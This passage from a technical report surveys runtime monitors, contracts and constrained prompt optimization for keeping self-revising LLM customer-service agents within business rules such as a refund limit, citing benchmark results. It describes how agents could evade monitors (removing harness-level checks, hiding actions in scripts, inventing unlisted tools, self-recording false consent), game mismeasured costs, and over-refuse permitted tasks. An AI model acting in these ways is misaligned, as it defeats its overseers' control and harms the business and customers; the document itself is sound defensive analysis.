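| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

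Part of the gain in success comes from the scoring, because an agent without a monitor gets no credit for a task it completed by breaking a rule. But a blocked call can also steer an agent back to the right procedure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) likewise found that blocking calls with a few small Python tests could raise both task success and compliance.

The monitor made the most difference in 17 further retail tasks, in which a simulated customer lied to get something the policy forbids, such as a refund on somebody else's order. Without a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these runs and GPT-5 in 4%. With Agent-C, neither did. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

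AgentSpec reached 84.1% conformance on retail tasks and 79.3% on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, using rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it. Its success rate on airline tasks, 38.7%, was slightly higher than Agent-C's. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a monitor.

### What "100% conformance" measures

Kamath and colleagues assessed conformance by examining the trace of tool calls after each run. They had translated the company policy into Agent-C's rules, and Agent-C allows only calls that fit those rules, so their proof comes close to guaranteeing a perfect score. The score confirms that the software works but does not test whether the rules capture the policy. An agent that made no tool calls would break no ban on a tool call, and on the airline tasks more than half of the fully conforming runs failed.

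The τ-bench retail policy also forbids the agent to invent information or give subjective recommendations. The agent could do either in a message without making a forbidden tool call. The policy requires the customer's explicit consent before the agent changes an order. Agent-C checks for this consent through a tool called "action_confirmed", but the agent itself calls that tool, so an agent that recorded a consent the customer never gave would pass the check. The retailer avoids this problem for R1 by keeping the approval record out of the agent's reach.

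Monitors do less well when researchers compare their verdicts with labelled examples. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that also checks whole traces with a logic solver. On 152 labelled runs of real agents, the monitor caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It beat AgentSpec and other monitors that judge one call at a time, mainly on violations spread over several steps. The solver's reasoning is exact, so the remaining errors probably arise when software translates rules and raw logs into logic. Catching 95.8% of violations would not be enough for R1, but R1 needs only a number and a flag from a database, which leaves much less room for mistranslation.

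### Why a monitor survives self-revision

A monitor checks the action, regardless of who or what produced it. If the agent rewrites its refund workflow, drops R1 from its prompt or behaves differently after retraining, the monitor still receives the next refund as an amount and an order number.

The induction from earlier makes this precise. Let $G$ be the monitor's test and $\mathit{Next}_n$ the steps that version $n$ of the agent would take. The steps that actually happen satisfy both, and the proof of R1 needs only $G$:

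$$\mathit{Inv} \wedge G \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}' \quad\text{implies}\quad \mathit{Inv} \wedge (\mathit{Next}_n \wedge G) \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}' \ \text{ for every } n.$$

The retailer therefore proves R1 for the monitor and doesn't have to repeat the proof when the agent changes. If R1 were a rule in a prompt, the retailer would have to test it again after each revision.

The argument depends on where the monitor runs. AgentSpec intercepts a function in LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, and Agent-C is interleaved with the model's text generation. Both are part of the harness, so an agent that can edit its workflow code might remove them. VIGIL treats the agent and its skills as untrusted and runs outside them, as the retailer's refund checker does.

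### Effects and tools that the monitor misses

A monitor can miss some effects, such as the cash that the goodwill-voucher tool also paid out. Schneider warns more generally that a ban on sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send one, including those deep in the system.

A monitor that checks tool calls may not see everything a call does. If the agent writes a script that issues forty refunds and runs it with one call, the monitor receives one event, "run script". Li and colleagues assume that their monitor receives a complete record, and they exclude anything that happens inside an opaque script. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading copies of a confidential file. The rule can refer directly to copying and writing files if the agent has a separate tool for each, but if the agent has only a general command line, each event is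 a string of text and the rule can only approximate what its author meant. The retailer can avoid this problem by giving the agent a few specific tools instead of a command line, though this leaves the agent less freedom to invent new ways of working.

Self-revision makes new tools a recurring problem. Agent-C assumes a fixed set of tools, and its proof relies on the fact that calling a tool no rule mentions can't break any rule. If the agent builds a tool called "loyalty_credit", the monitor will let it through until someone writes a rule for it. The retailer could block every unknown tool by default. One of the household robot's rules works this way, allowing it to pour only onto listed objects such as houseplants. That is safer, but a person then has to review each useful new tool. A monitor at the payment system reduces the need for review, because a new tool that moves money still has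 to go through the same check.

The monitor's inputs can also be false. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rules using more of the trace can distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones more precisely, but they also depend on content an attacker may have written. If a rule permits a larger refund when the item "arrived damaged", and the only evidence is the customer's message, a customer can get the larger refund by falsely claiming damage.

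Free text is the hardest case. The agent makes promises and product claims through tools that send messages or publish descriptions, so the monitor receives the full text before the customer does. It still has no exact test for whether the text violates R4 or R5. It can block a message that contains a forbidden phrase, but the agent can make the same promise in other words.

### When a blocked agent gets stuck

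When a monitor blocks an action, the agent still has an unfinished task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that follow company manuals, such as one for booking business trips. That manual requires the agent to check the distance first, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. Agents without a monitor often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. With a monitor that only blocked calls, agents could keep repeating the same forbidden call.

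Blocking too many actions can do more harm than blocking none. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to check each action against the written policy. On retail tasks, it raised Qwen3-32B's conformance from 37.7% to 77.1% but cut the model's success rate from 25.5% to 9.6%.

When MENTOR blocks a call, it also names a permitted one that would help complete an unfinished duty. It translates the manual into logic and models the task as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. Before the agent starts work, software marks the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable, and the calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. In tests across eight domains, small open models with this monitor complied with their manuals more often than commercial models without it.

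The retailer's message at step 2 of the R1 trace should therefore be "Request approval for this order, then try again" instead of "Refund denied". MENTOR also stops an agent from declaring a task finished while a duty is open, so a withdrawal could stay on the agent's list until the repayment has gone out. This makes R2 more likely to hold, but the agent could still be working on the case when 24 March ends, so the retailer also needs the automatic payment on day 11.

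## Contracts: stating what the agent may assume and must guarantee

If a repayment goes out on day 16, a monitor's log shows that the retailer missed R2's deadline, but not whether the agent, an absent approver or the bank caused the delay. A contract states in advance what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee if those assumptions hold. Contracts let the retailer trace a failure to whoever caused it and replace one component with another that meets the same contract.

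### Design by contract

The idea comes from ordinary programming. Bertrand Meyer's method, design by contract, attaches three kinds of condition to a piece of software. For the function that pays the retailer's refunds, they might be:

- Precondition, which the caller must ensure: the order exists, and a refund of $x$ euros would keep the total within 200 euros or has an approval on record.
- Postcondition, which the function must ensure: the payment system has sent exactly $x$ euros, and the recorded total has risen by $x$.
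- Class invariant, which must hold before and after every call: the total is at most 200 euros or an approval is on record.

The agent is at fault if it requests a refund on an order that doesn't exist, while the function is at fault if it sends 80 euros twice.

In ordinary software, each side can rely on the other's half of the contract without rechecking it, because code determines what each side does. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is no longer true when a language model does part of the work. A postcondition on a model's reply can be relied on only if the surrounding program checks the reply. Preconditions also need checking when the caller is an agent, so the refund function must itself check that the total would stay within the limit.

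*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adapts Meyer's method to agents in companies. Preconditions become the evidence the agent needs and the requester's authority. Postconditions become a set of acceptable outcomes, since an agent may solve a problem in several ways. Invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces.

Song's contracts distinguish a failed lookup from a confirmed zero, which matters for R1. If the database times out during a lookup of the refund total, a poorly written program may read the missing figure as zero and allow another 150 euros. Under Song's contracts, the agent must instead either decline to act or pass the case to a person.

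These contracts also leave out how the agent does its work. Tests, tool settings and monitoring refer to numbered rules in the contract, but the contract never refers back to them. The agent could rename its tools and reorganize its refund workflow without changing the text of R1. Song adds one absolute rule, that an optimizer may not change its own scoring criteria. The paper proposes the method as good practice and illustrates it with constructed examples, but it reports no controlled experiment and gives no evidence of how much the method helps.

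### Assumptions, guarantees and fault

Engineers who combine software with machinery use a more general form, the assume-guarantee contract. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component relies on, and $\mathcal{G}$ the set in which the component does its duty. A component whose possible behaviours are $M$ satisfies the contract if

$$M \subseteq \mathcal{G} \cup \overline{\mathcal{A}}.$$

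So in every run, either the component meets its guarantee or its assumption has failed. Suppose the agent assumes that a policy service supplies the correct refund limit, and guarantees to stay within that limit. If the service wrongly reports a limit of 2,000 euros and the agent refunds 900, the service is at fault.

A new version of a component can safely replace the old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. An agent might rewrite its refund workflow so that it works only for customers with an account. The new workflow could pass every test on account holders, but it is not a valid replacement because it assumes that every customer has an account, which the old one did not.

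Under this formula, a component satisfies its contract whenever the assumption fails, which is a drawback for a business. If the retailer wrote "customers tell the truth" into the agent's assumptions, every refund obtained by lying would comply with the contract. R1 should therefore assume only that the refund total and the approval record are correct.

### A promise as a pending obligation

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* introduced ContrAgent in September 2026. The system applies assume-guarantee contracts to an agent's tool calls. The contract writer chooses from a fixed list of tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or whether an amount is below a limit, and combines them into rules about the whole trace using terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually". ContrAgent then checks each proposed call without consulting a language model.

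In this notation, a simple version of R4 is

$$\Box(\mathit{promise} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{kept}),$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "at some point before the trace ends". Suppose a customer wants to return a scarf, and the agent offers to email her a label.

| Event | Open promise | Value of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks how to return the scarf | None | Active |
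| The agent writes, "I'll email you a return label" | Label | Active |
| The agent looks up her address | Label | Active |
| Either the agent emails the label | None | Active |
| Or the session ends without a label | Label | Fail |

"Active" means only that nothing has yet permanently broken the contract, so it does not show that the agent has met its guarantee. A contract becomes "idle" when its assumption fails permanently, and the guarantee then no longer binds the agent.

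At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any open obligation, and the contract fails if the agent still does nothing. This makes the end of the session the deadline for any obligation that doesn't specify one. A stricter contract requires the agent to send the label as its next action. ContrAgent then blocks any other tool call, but neither contract can force the agent to act.

The formula also does not count promises. If the agent promises labels for two orders and then emails only one, that email satisfies the formula for both. The retailer therefore needs a separate obligation for each promise, identified by order and action.

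ContrAgent's check for conflicting rules has a similar gap. It tests whether an agent could satisfy all the contracts together, and an agent that never promises anything satisfies every rule that begins "if the agent promises". The check would therefore pass a set of contracts that required the retailer both to retain invoices and to keep any promise to delete them. To find the conflict, the retailer has to add the condition that the agent makes such a promise.

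### Promises that outlast a session

Most promises that matter to a customer come due after the conversation ends. If the agent writes on Tuesday, "Your replacement will arrive by Friday", and the session ends ten minutes later, the contract fails on Tuesday under the formula above, although nobody has broken a promise. If the retailer instead discards open obligations when a session closes, nothing will detect a missed delivery on Friday. ContrAgent's definitions cover a single session that starts with an empty history. ContrAgent has a test for the time since an event, but its formal model does not include that test.

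The retailer can divide R4 between two contracts, linked by a ledger of promises:

- The agent guarantees that no message containing a promise goes out until the ledger holds an entry with the order, the action and the due date.
- A follow-up service assumes that the ledger is complete. It guarantees that, by a set time before each due date, either the promised action is under way or a named member of staff has the case.

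The follow-up service assumes exactly what the agent guarantees. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes building an agent's entire safety system from guarantees and assumptions matched in this way, with checks on the plan, the current situation and the execution.

Dividing the rule also makes part of it easier to enforce. "No promise without an entry" is a safety property, so a monitor can block any message that violates it, if some component can recognize a promise in free text. Ensuring that follow-ups happen on time is harder, but the follow-up service can be ordinary scheduling software that the agent never revises.

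The agent should be able to add promises to the ledger but not delete them, and it should need outside evidence, such as the courier's delivery record, to close one. The ledger then stays intact through compaction and retraining, and each new version of the agent inherits it.

If the courier loses the parcel, the contracts correctly assign the fault, but the customer still has no coat on Friday. R4 requires the retailer to keep every promise, and the customer won't see a failed assumption as an excuse for breaking one. The retailer could have the agent promise only what the retailer controls, such as dispatch by Wednesday, and give Friday as the courier's estimate. It could also add a fallback guarantee for lost parcels, such as a second coat by express delivery.

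### Four tests of ContrAgent

ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, the company where two of its three authors work. ContrAgent's evaluation uses four existing benchmarks, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier.

SOPBench is closest to the retailer's situation. It covers seven kinds of customer service, including a bank, a hotel and an online market, and each task either complies with a written procedure or breaks it. The table gives average results for Gemini 2.5 Flash over 40 tasks of each kind.

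| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, it completed only 18% of permitted tasks. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked 45% of forbidden tasks instead of 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence that a contract outside the model still works when the model changes. The weaker agent also completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent, 68% instead of 90%, because a contract doesn't make the agent more capable.

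The contracts did worse on replays of older runs, catching about 75% of the 5,435 recorded runs that broke a procedure. In nearly all the runs they missed, the software had read the events correctly, but the contracts did not cover what went wrong.

AgentDojo tests attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, such as emails and search results. In recorded runs by 22 models, ContrAgent cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. The paper also reports a rate of 1.7%, but those contracts were derived from the same attacks they were tested on. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some did their harm in the text of the agent's reply, where R4 and R5 apply.

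ContrAgent scored 91.8% on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Human raters scored about 89%. The score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

Results on the last benchmark, τ²-bench, depended heavily on which rules were checked. ContrAgent checked 4,464 recorded customer-service runs against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the type of service, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at every one of those tasks. Nearly all its successful runs broke a ban on sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successful and compliant attempts rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. A retailer that gave a formatting rule the same weight as R1 would learn little from the total number of breaches.

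### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) accepts that a language model will sometimes break its rules and asks how often it may do so. A single breach of a hard rule violates the contract, but the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers soon afterwards. For the retailer, R1 would be hard and the brand voice in R5 soft, because the agent can't easily recover an overpaid refund but can follow a stiff sentence with a better one.

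An agent satisfies the contract with parameters $p$, $\delta$ and $k$ if two statements hold for a session:

- With probability at least $p$, it keeps all the hard rules at every step.
- With probability at least $p$, whenever the share of soft rules it is keeping falls below $1-\delta$, that share returns to at least $1-\delta$ within $k$ steps.

With ten soft rules, $\delta = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, the agent may break one rule at any time. If it breaks three, it has two steps to get back to following nine.

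Recovery makes long sessions much more dependable. Suppose the agent keeps its soft rules with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps. It gets through 100 steps without a slip about 37% of the time. If it recovers from each slip with probability 0.95, the chance that some slip goes uncorrected is at most $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.05$, so the session is acceptable at least 95% of the time. This calculation does not apply to R1, because a hard rule allows no recovery.

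Bhardwaj also models drift, the gradual movement of an agent away from its specification. The drift score $D$ combines the share of rules the agent is breaking with the difference between its recent mix of actions and the mix in a reference session. The model assumes that

$$dD = (\alpha - \gamma D)\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which drift builds up, $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise. Drift settles where the build-up and the correction balance, at an average of $\alpha/\gamma$. If $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the average is 0.1.

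This "drift bound" is an average, so an individual session can exceed it. The score is also a poor fit for a self-revising agent. If the agent finds that offering an exchange early pleases customers, its mix of actions changes and its drift score rises, even though it has broken no rule. The retailer wants to keep the fixed constraints separate from the free parameters, but the score combines them.

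Bhardwaj tested the approach in 1,980 sessions, with seven models from six companies. In the main experiment, the models acted as financial advisers. Some sessions included the contract in the model's instructions and ran a monitor, while others did neither. A language model judged every turn. The models' average compliance with the hard rules ranged from 88% to 100% with the contract and from 84% to 100% without it.

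These figures are the average share of hard rules kept, not the share of sessions without a breach. Mistral Large 3, which kept 88%, still averaged about four hard violations per session. The software logged these violations but did not try to correct them.

The soft-rule results are harder to interpret. The evaluator found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with the contract and at most 0.3 without it. Bhardwaj concludes that contracts make hidden violations visible. But the evaluator checked recordings of the no-contract sessions against the same rules, so it should have found hidden violations there too. Either the contract led agents to break more soft rules, or the evaluator treated the two groups differently.

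The evidence for the drift bound is also thin. Drift never exceeded 0.264 in any of four models over twelve turns, but it was still rising towards the end. In GPT-5.2, it rose from about 0.08 over the first eight turns to 0.17 at the twelfth. The sessions were too short to show that drift levels off.

### Why a high probability is not an invariant

For safety-critical uses, Bhardwaj suggests a $p$ of at least 0.99. If each session independently has a 99% chance of passing without a hard breach, the chance that 1,000 sessions all do so is

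$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. The retailer should expect ten sessions with a breach. For a 95% chance of 1,000 clean sessions, it would need a breach rate of about one in 19,500. An invariant rules out a breach in any session, however many there are, as long as its assumptions hold.

The calculation treats sessions as independent. The first paper similarly assumed that agents working in sequence fail independently when it multiplied their reliabilities. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested that second assumption in August 2026. One agent handed retail and financial tasks to another, and fixed code scored each agent's work. The table shows the results of 6,000 tasks in which both agents ran on the same small Mistral model.

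| Result | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents comply | 38% | 60% |
| Both agents fail | 15% | 36% |

When at least one agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. Multiplying their reliabilities therefore underestimates the reliability of a process in which both agents must succeed, and overestimates that of a process in which the second agent catches the first one's mistakes. If the retailer has a copy of the same model review product claims for R5, it gets much less protection than it would if the two failed independently.

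Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap to between 74% and 79%. Choosing that model from a different company did not consistently help further. A bad handover can spoil the next agent's work, which could explain some of the overlap, but the pattern also appeared when the agents worked separately.

The experiment did not compare separate customer sessions, but failures could cluster there too. One bad prompt revision might cause breaches in every conversation until someone reverses it. In the extreme case, where 1,000 sessions all pass or all fail together, there is a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of 1,000, so the expected number is still ten.

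Bhardwaj and colleagues also derive a guarantee that does not assume independence. Four copies of a model all complied on 53% of tasks, and the method could certify a rate of at least 41%. Such a certificate applies only to the task mix, model versions and arrangement of agents in the data. The retailer would need to collect new data and certify its agent again after retraining it.

### How much of the contract deployed code enforces

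Weng and colleagues examined how far working software follows any of this. Their October 2026 study covers 496 places where a program calls a language model, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. They rank constraints by how firmly the program upholds them:

- Prompt-only: the program asks the model to comply and never checks.
- Code-checked: the program tests the result and rejects or repairs a bad one.
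- Capability-bound: the model has no means of breaking the constraint, for example because it lacks the tool.

The programs enforced 78% of their constraints through code or limited capabilities, but 67% of the constraints on the request to the model were stated only in the prompt. Code could easily have checked 268 of these, such as the maximum length of a list.

The 78% figure covers only constraints that developers had thought of. To find the missing ones, Weng and colleagues had an AI agent describe what each call was for, without saying how the code worked. A separate agent that never saw the code then worked out what constraints such a job requires. Human reviewers checked these lists, although other analysts might have written somewhat different ones.

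By this standard, the programs did not fully meet 63% of the necessary constraints. About 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, but only 5.3% satisfied their whole contract. A typical program checked that it could parse the model's reply, but not that the action in the reply was allowed. Calls whose results directly controlled what the program did next were barely better protected than the others.

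Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, for example, has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the program approves the call. A refund checker with this flaw would approve any refund it failed to check.

Most of the gaps were harmless in practice. Weng and colleagues found that 17% were technically exploitable, and that in 7% the missing constraint would have blocked or limited the harm. They traced that 7% to 60 faults and triggered 38 of them in tests. Small code changes that enforced the missing constraint stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and completely fixed 23 of the faults. Some of the remaining faults required a judgment about meaning, which a simple check could not provide.

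Refusals by the model or its provider's safety mechanism blocked the dangerous output in 15 of the 22 cases where a fault did not trigger. A business that relies on such refusals could lose this protection when it retrains or replaces the model, even if no one changes the code.

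## Constrained optimization: improving the agent within limits

Constrained optimization searches for the best-scoring option among those that keep specified measures within limits. The retailer can use it to find which of the permitted prompts works best; a monitor or a contract can stop a bad action but can't make that comparison. Constrained optimization suits many of the retailer's everyday targets, but it cannot make R1 an invariant, because its limits apply to averages that it estimates from a finite number of tests.

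### Rewards, costs and limits

Let $p$ be a prompt, $R(p)$ the average reward it earns, $C_i(p)$ the average of some cost, and $\tau_i$ the limit on that cost. The problem is

$$\max_{p}\ R(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(p) \le \tau_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

For the retailer, $R(p)$ might be the share of complaints that the agent resolves. $C_1(p)$ might be the share of replies longer than 150 words, with a limit of 2%. A prompt is feasible if it meets every limit.

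A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for each cost and maximize the result. But the retailer has to guess the penalty, and the score doesn't include the 2% limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one of the paper's tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalties tried, from tiny to huge, produced exactly 70%. Among those that met the requirement, the one that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusted the penalty during training.

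A fixed penalty also makes it easier to relax a rule unnoticed. Raising a limit from 2% to 5% is a visible change that someone at the retailer can question, whereas lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning.

### Multipliers as adjustable prices

The adjustable version uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

$$J(p, \lambda) = R(p) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\,\bigl(C_i(p) - \tau_i\bigr), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

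Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for exceeding limit $i$. The search alternates between finding a prompt with a high $J$ and adjusting the multipliers, raising $\lambda_i$ when the agent exceeds limit $i$ and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, a 2025 paper on training language models within a harm limit, the multiplier rose while the model was too harmful and fell once the model met the limit.

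The method comes from research on constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process models an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward for each one. A constrained one adds costs and limits their expected totals. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. That work also established that the best policy within the limits may have to choose between actions at random.

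That result means the best policy can involve breaking a business rule as often as the limit allows. Suppose the agent can handle a refund by a fast route, which resolves more complaints but breaks a rule 4% of the time, or by a slow route that never breaks it. If the limit on breaches is 1%, the best policy takes the fast route in a quarter of cases. It uses the whole allowance because each permitted breach earns some reward.

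Adjusting the price does not always lead to the best feasible prompt. Suppose the retailer relaxes its length limit to 20% and has three candidates:

| Prompt | Complaints resolved | Replies over 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% |
| B | 55% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 50% |

B is the best prompt that meets the limit. But B scores at least as high as A only if $\lambda \le 0.75$, and at least as high as C only if $\lambda \ge 1.17$, so no value of $\lambda$ ranks B first. A multiplier that responds to violations would rise until A ranked first, then fall until C did. Ramirez and colleagues solved the same difficulty in a continuous problem by damping the changes in the multiplier. An optimizer that chooses among a few texts should also check the limits directly before it picks one.

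### One round of CAPO

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, apply the method to an agent's system prompt. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. The agent's model stays fixed, and CAPO keeps a pool of prompts and one multiplier for each limit. In their customer-service tests, a round runs as follows:

1. The agent tries each prompt in the pool on sample tasks, and CAPO computes its score $J$ from the measured reward and costs.
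2. CAPO picks four prompts at random, favouring those with high scores.
3. A language model summarizes what went wrong under each of the four, grouped by limit. A language model then writes two revisions of each, using the summary and the current multipliers to decide what to fix first.
4. The agent tries the new prompts, and CAPO scores them too.
5. CAPO takes the costs $\hat C_i$ of the best-scoring prompt and updates each multiplier.
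6. The six best prompts stay in the pool for the next round.

With a step size $\beta$, the update in step 5 is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \beta\,(\hat C_i - \tau_i),$$

except that CAPO keeps every multiplier between 0 and 10. Suppose the retailer's limit on overlong replies is 0.02, the observed rate is 0.08 and the step size is 5. The multiplier rises by $5 \times (0.08 - 0.02) = 0.3$, for example from 1.0 to 1.3. If the rate in the next round is 0.01, the multiplier falls by 0.05.

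The rewriting step depends on observed failures, so the search has to let the agent fail. The retailer should therefore run the search on simulated customers with a test payment system.

### What CAPO's limits measured, and what they cost

Dong and colleagues tested CAPO on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench with two task models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of task domain and model. In the same tests, APO and GEPA, which use a fixed score, each met every limit in one combination. MOPO, which looks for prompts that no other prompt beats on every measure at once, did not meet every limit in any combination.

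Dong and colleagues limited how often the agent transferred a customer to human staff, how many more tool calls it made than a reference solution, and how long the system prompt was. They set the first two limits relative to the agent's behavior with the starting prompt in training, and none of the three limits resembles R1.

The table gives the share of tasks completed. In every row, the rival with the highest success had broken at least one limit.

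| Tasks and model | Starting prompt | CAPO | Most successful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5-mini | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| Airline, GPT-5.1 | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| Retail, GPT-5-mini | 50% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5.1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Telecom, GPT-5-mini | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Telecom, GPT-5.1 | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |

Meeting the limits sometimes lowered task success considerably. On airline tasks with GPT-5.1, CAPO's completion rate was 20 points lower than the best rival's and 10 points lower than that of the starting prompt, which had broken two limits. Dong and colleagues write that CAPO's best feasible prompt at least matched the starting prompt in every combination of tasks and model, but their figures for this one contradict that.

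The tests were also small, with 20 dialogues for the airline and 40 each for retail and telecom. On airline tasks with GPT-5-mini, the agent made 104.9% more tool calls than the reference, just under the limit of 105%. The standard error was about 9 points, so a different set of 20 dialogues could easily have put the same prompt over the limit. In a further airline test, where the training tasks differed more from the evaluation tasks, transfers to staff rose from 5 to 25 per 100 dialogues, still within the limit of 35. The increase suggests how far a constrained metric can move when customers ask for different things.

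### An average can hide individual breaches

A 1% limit on breaches of R1 allows 500 breaches in 50,000 cases. If the agent overpays a customer by 100 euros in each breach, the retailer loses 50,000 euros even though the optimizer has met the limit.

The way the retailer measures the cost can make this worse. Suppose it records the unapproved refund total on each order minus 200 euros. An order with 100 euros refunded then scores −100 and cancels out one with 300 euros refunded, which breaks R1. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". It describes a language model whose average harm score was already below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training against the average didn't make that model any safer.

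Their remedy is to replace each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. The number of unsafe responses then fell during training. For R1, the retailer would count breaches. This stops breaches from being cancelled out, but a positive limit on the count still permits some.

Researchers chose averages because they are easier to work with. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains language models on separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm, starts by requiring every response to be harmless. It then limits the average harm instead, because guaranteeing that every possible response is safe is too hard.

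### What a clean test shows

Suppose a new prompt never breaks R1 in 300 independent tests. If its true breach rate were $q$, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the retailer can rule out only breach rates above about 1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it as the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about $3/n$ after $n$ cases without an event.

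In a separate chatbot experiment, Dong and colleagues allowed the model to fail to refuse at most 5% of harmful requests. The prompt that CAPO produced had no failures in 128 requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. To show that R1 fails in at most one case in 50,000, the retailer would need to run about 150,000 tests without a failure after each revision.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that nobody used them to choose the prompt. If the retailer compares 14 prompts on 40 cases each, and every prompt breaks R1 in 5% of cases, each has about a 13% chance of a clean result. If the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one prompt passes every case, and a search that selects for clean results will pick one that did. Testing the chosen prompt on new cases corrects this, provided that the retailer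 doesn't repeat the search until a prompt passes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds such uncertainty into the training method, which gives a probabilistic guarantee that the model meets its limit on expected harm. This is better than relying on a small-sample average alone, but it doesn't rule out an individual breach.

### When the measured cost is wrong

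An optimizer responds to the cost it measures, which may differ from the cost the retailer cares about. Dong and colleagues added random errors to the cost estimates that CAPO uses to set its multipliers and check the limits. With moderate errors, the final retail prompt still met the limits they examined, but the airline and telecom prompts did not.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because a search can find and exploit them. If the retailer's count for R1 leaves out goodwill vouchers, a prompt that encourages large ones will appear to cost nothing and may rank first in the pool. Similarly, an agent can lower its rate of transfers to staff by not transferring customers who need a person. Dong and colleagues warn that an optimizer could satisfy superficial compliance checks and still be harmful outside the tests.

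Harm that nobody measures can grow in the same way. In *LCO* (Wan, Chen et al., 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement. With GPT-4, the tweets tended to become more toxic in 76% of the sequences, although nobody had asked for that.

### Zero limits, large penalties and strict priority

Setting the limit for R1 at zero works in theory, because a count of breaches can't be negative, so a true average of zero means the probability of a breach is also zero. In practice, the retailer can measure only the average in its tests, not the true average. A language model also gives some small probability to a vast range of outputs, so a prompt alone is unlikely to bring the true rate to exactly zero.

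A zero limit also undermines the standard guarantee that suitable multipliers exist. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the theorem behind this guarantee assumes the feasible set has a non-empty interior. Roughly, some policies must have fewer breaches than the limit allows, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

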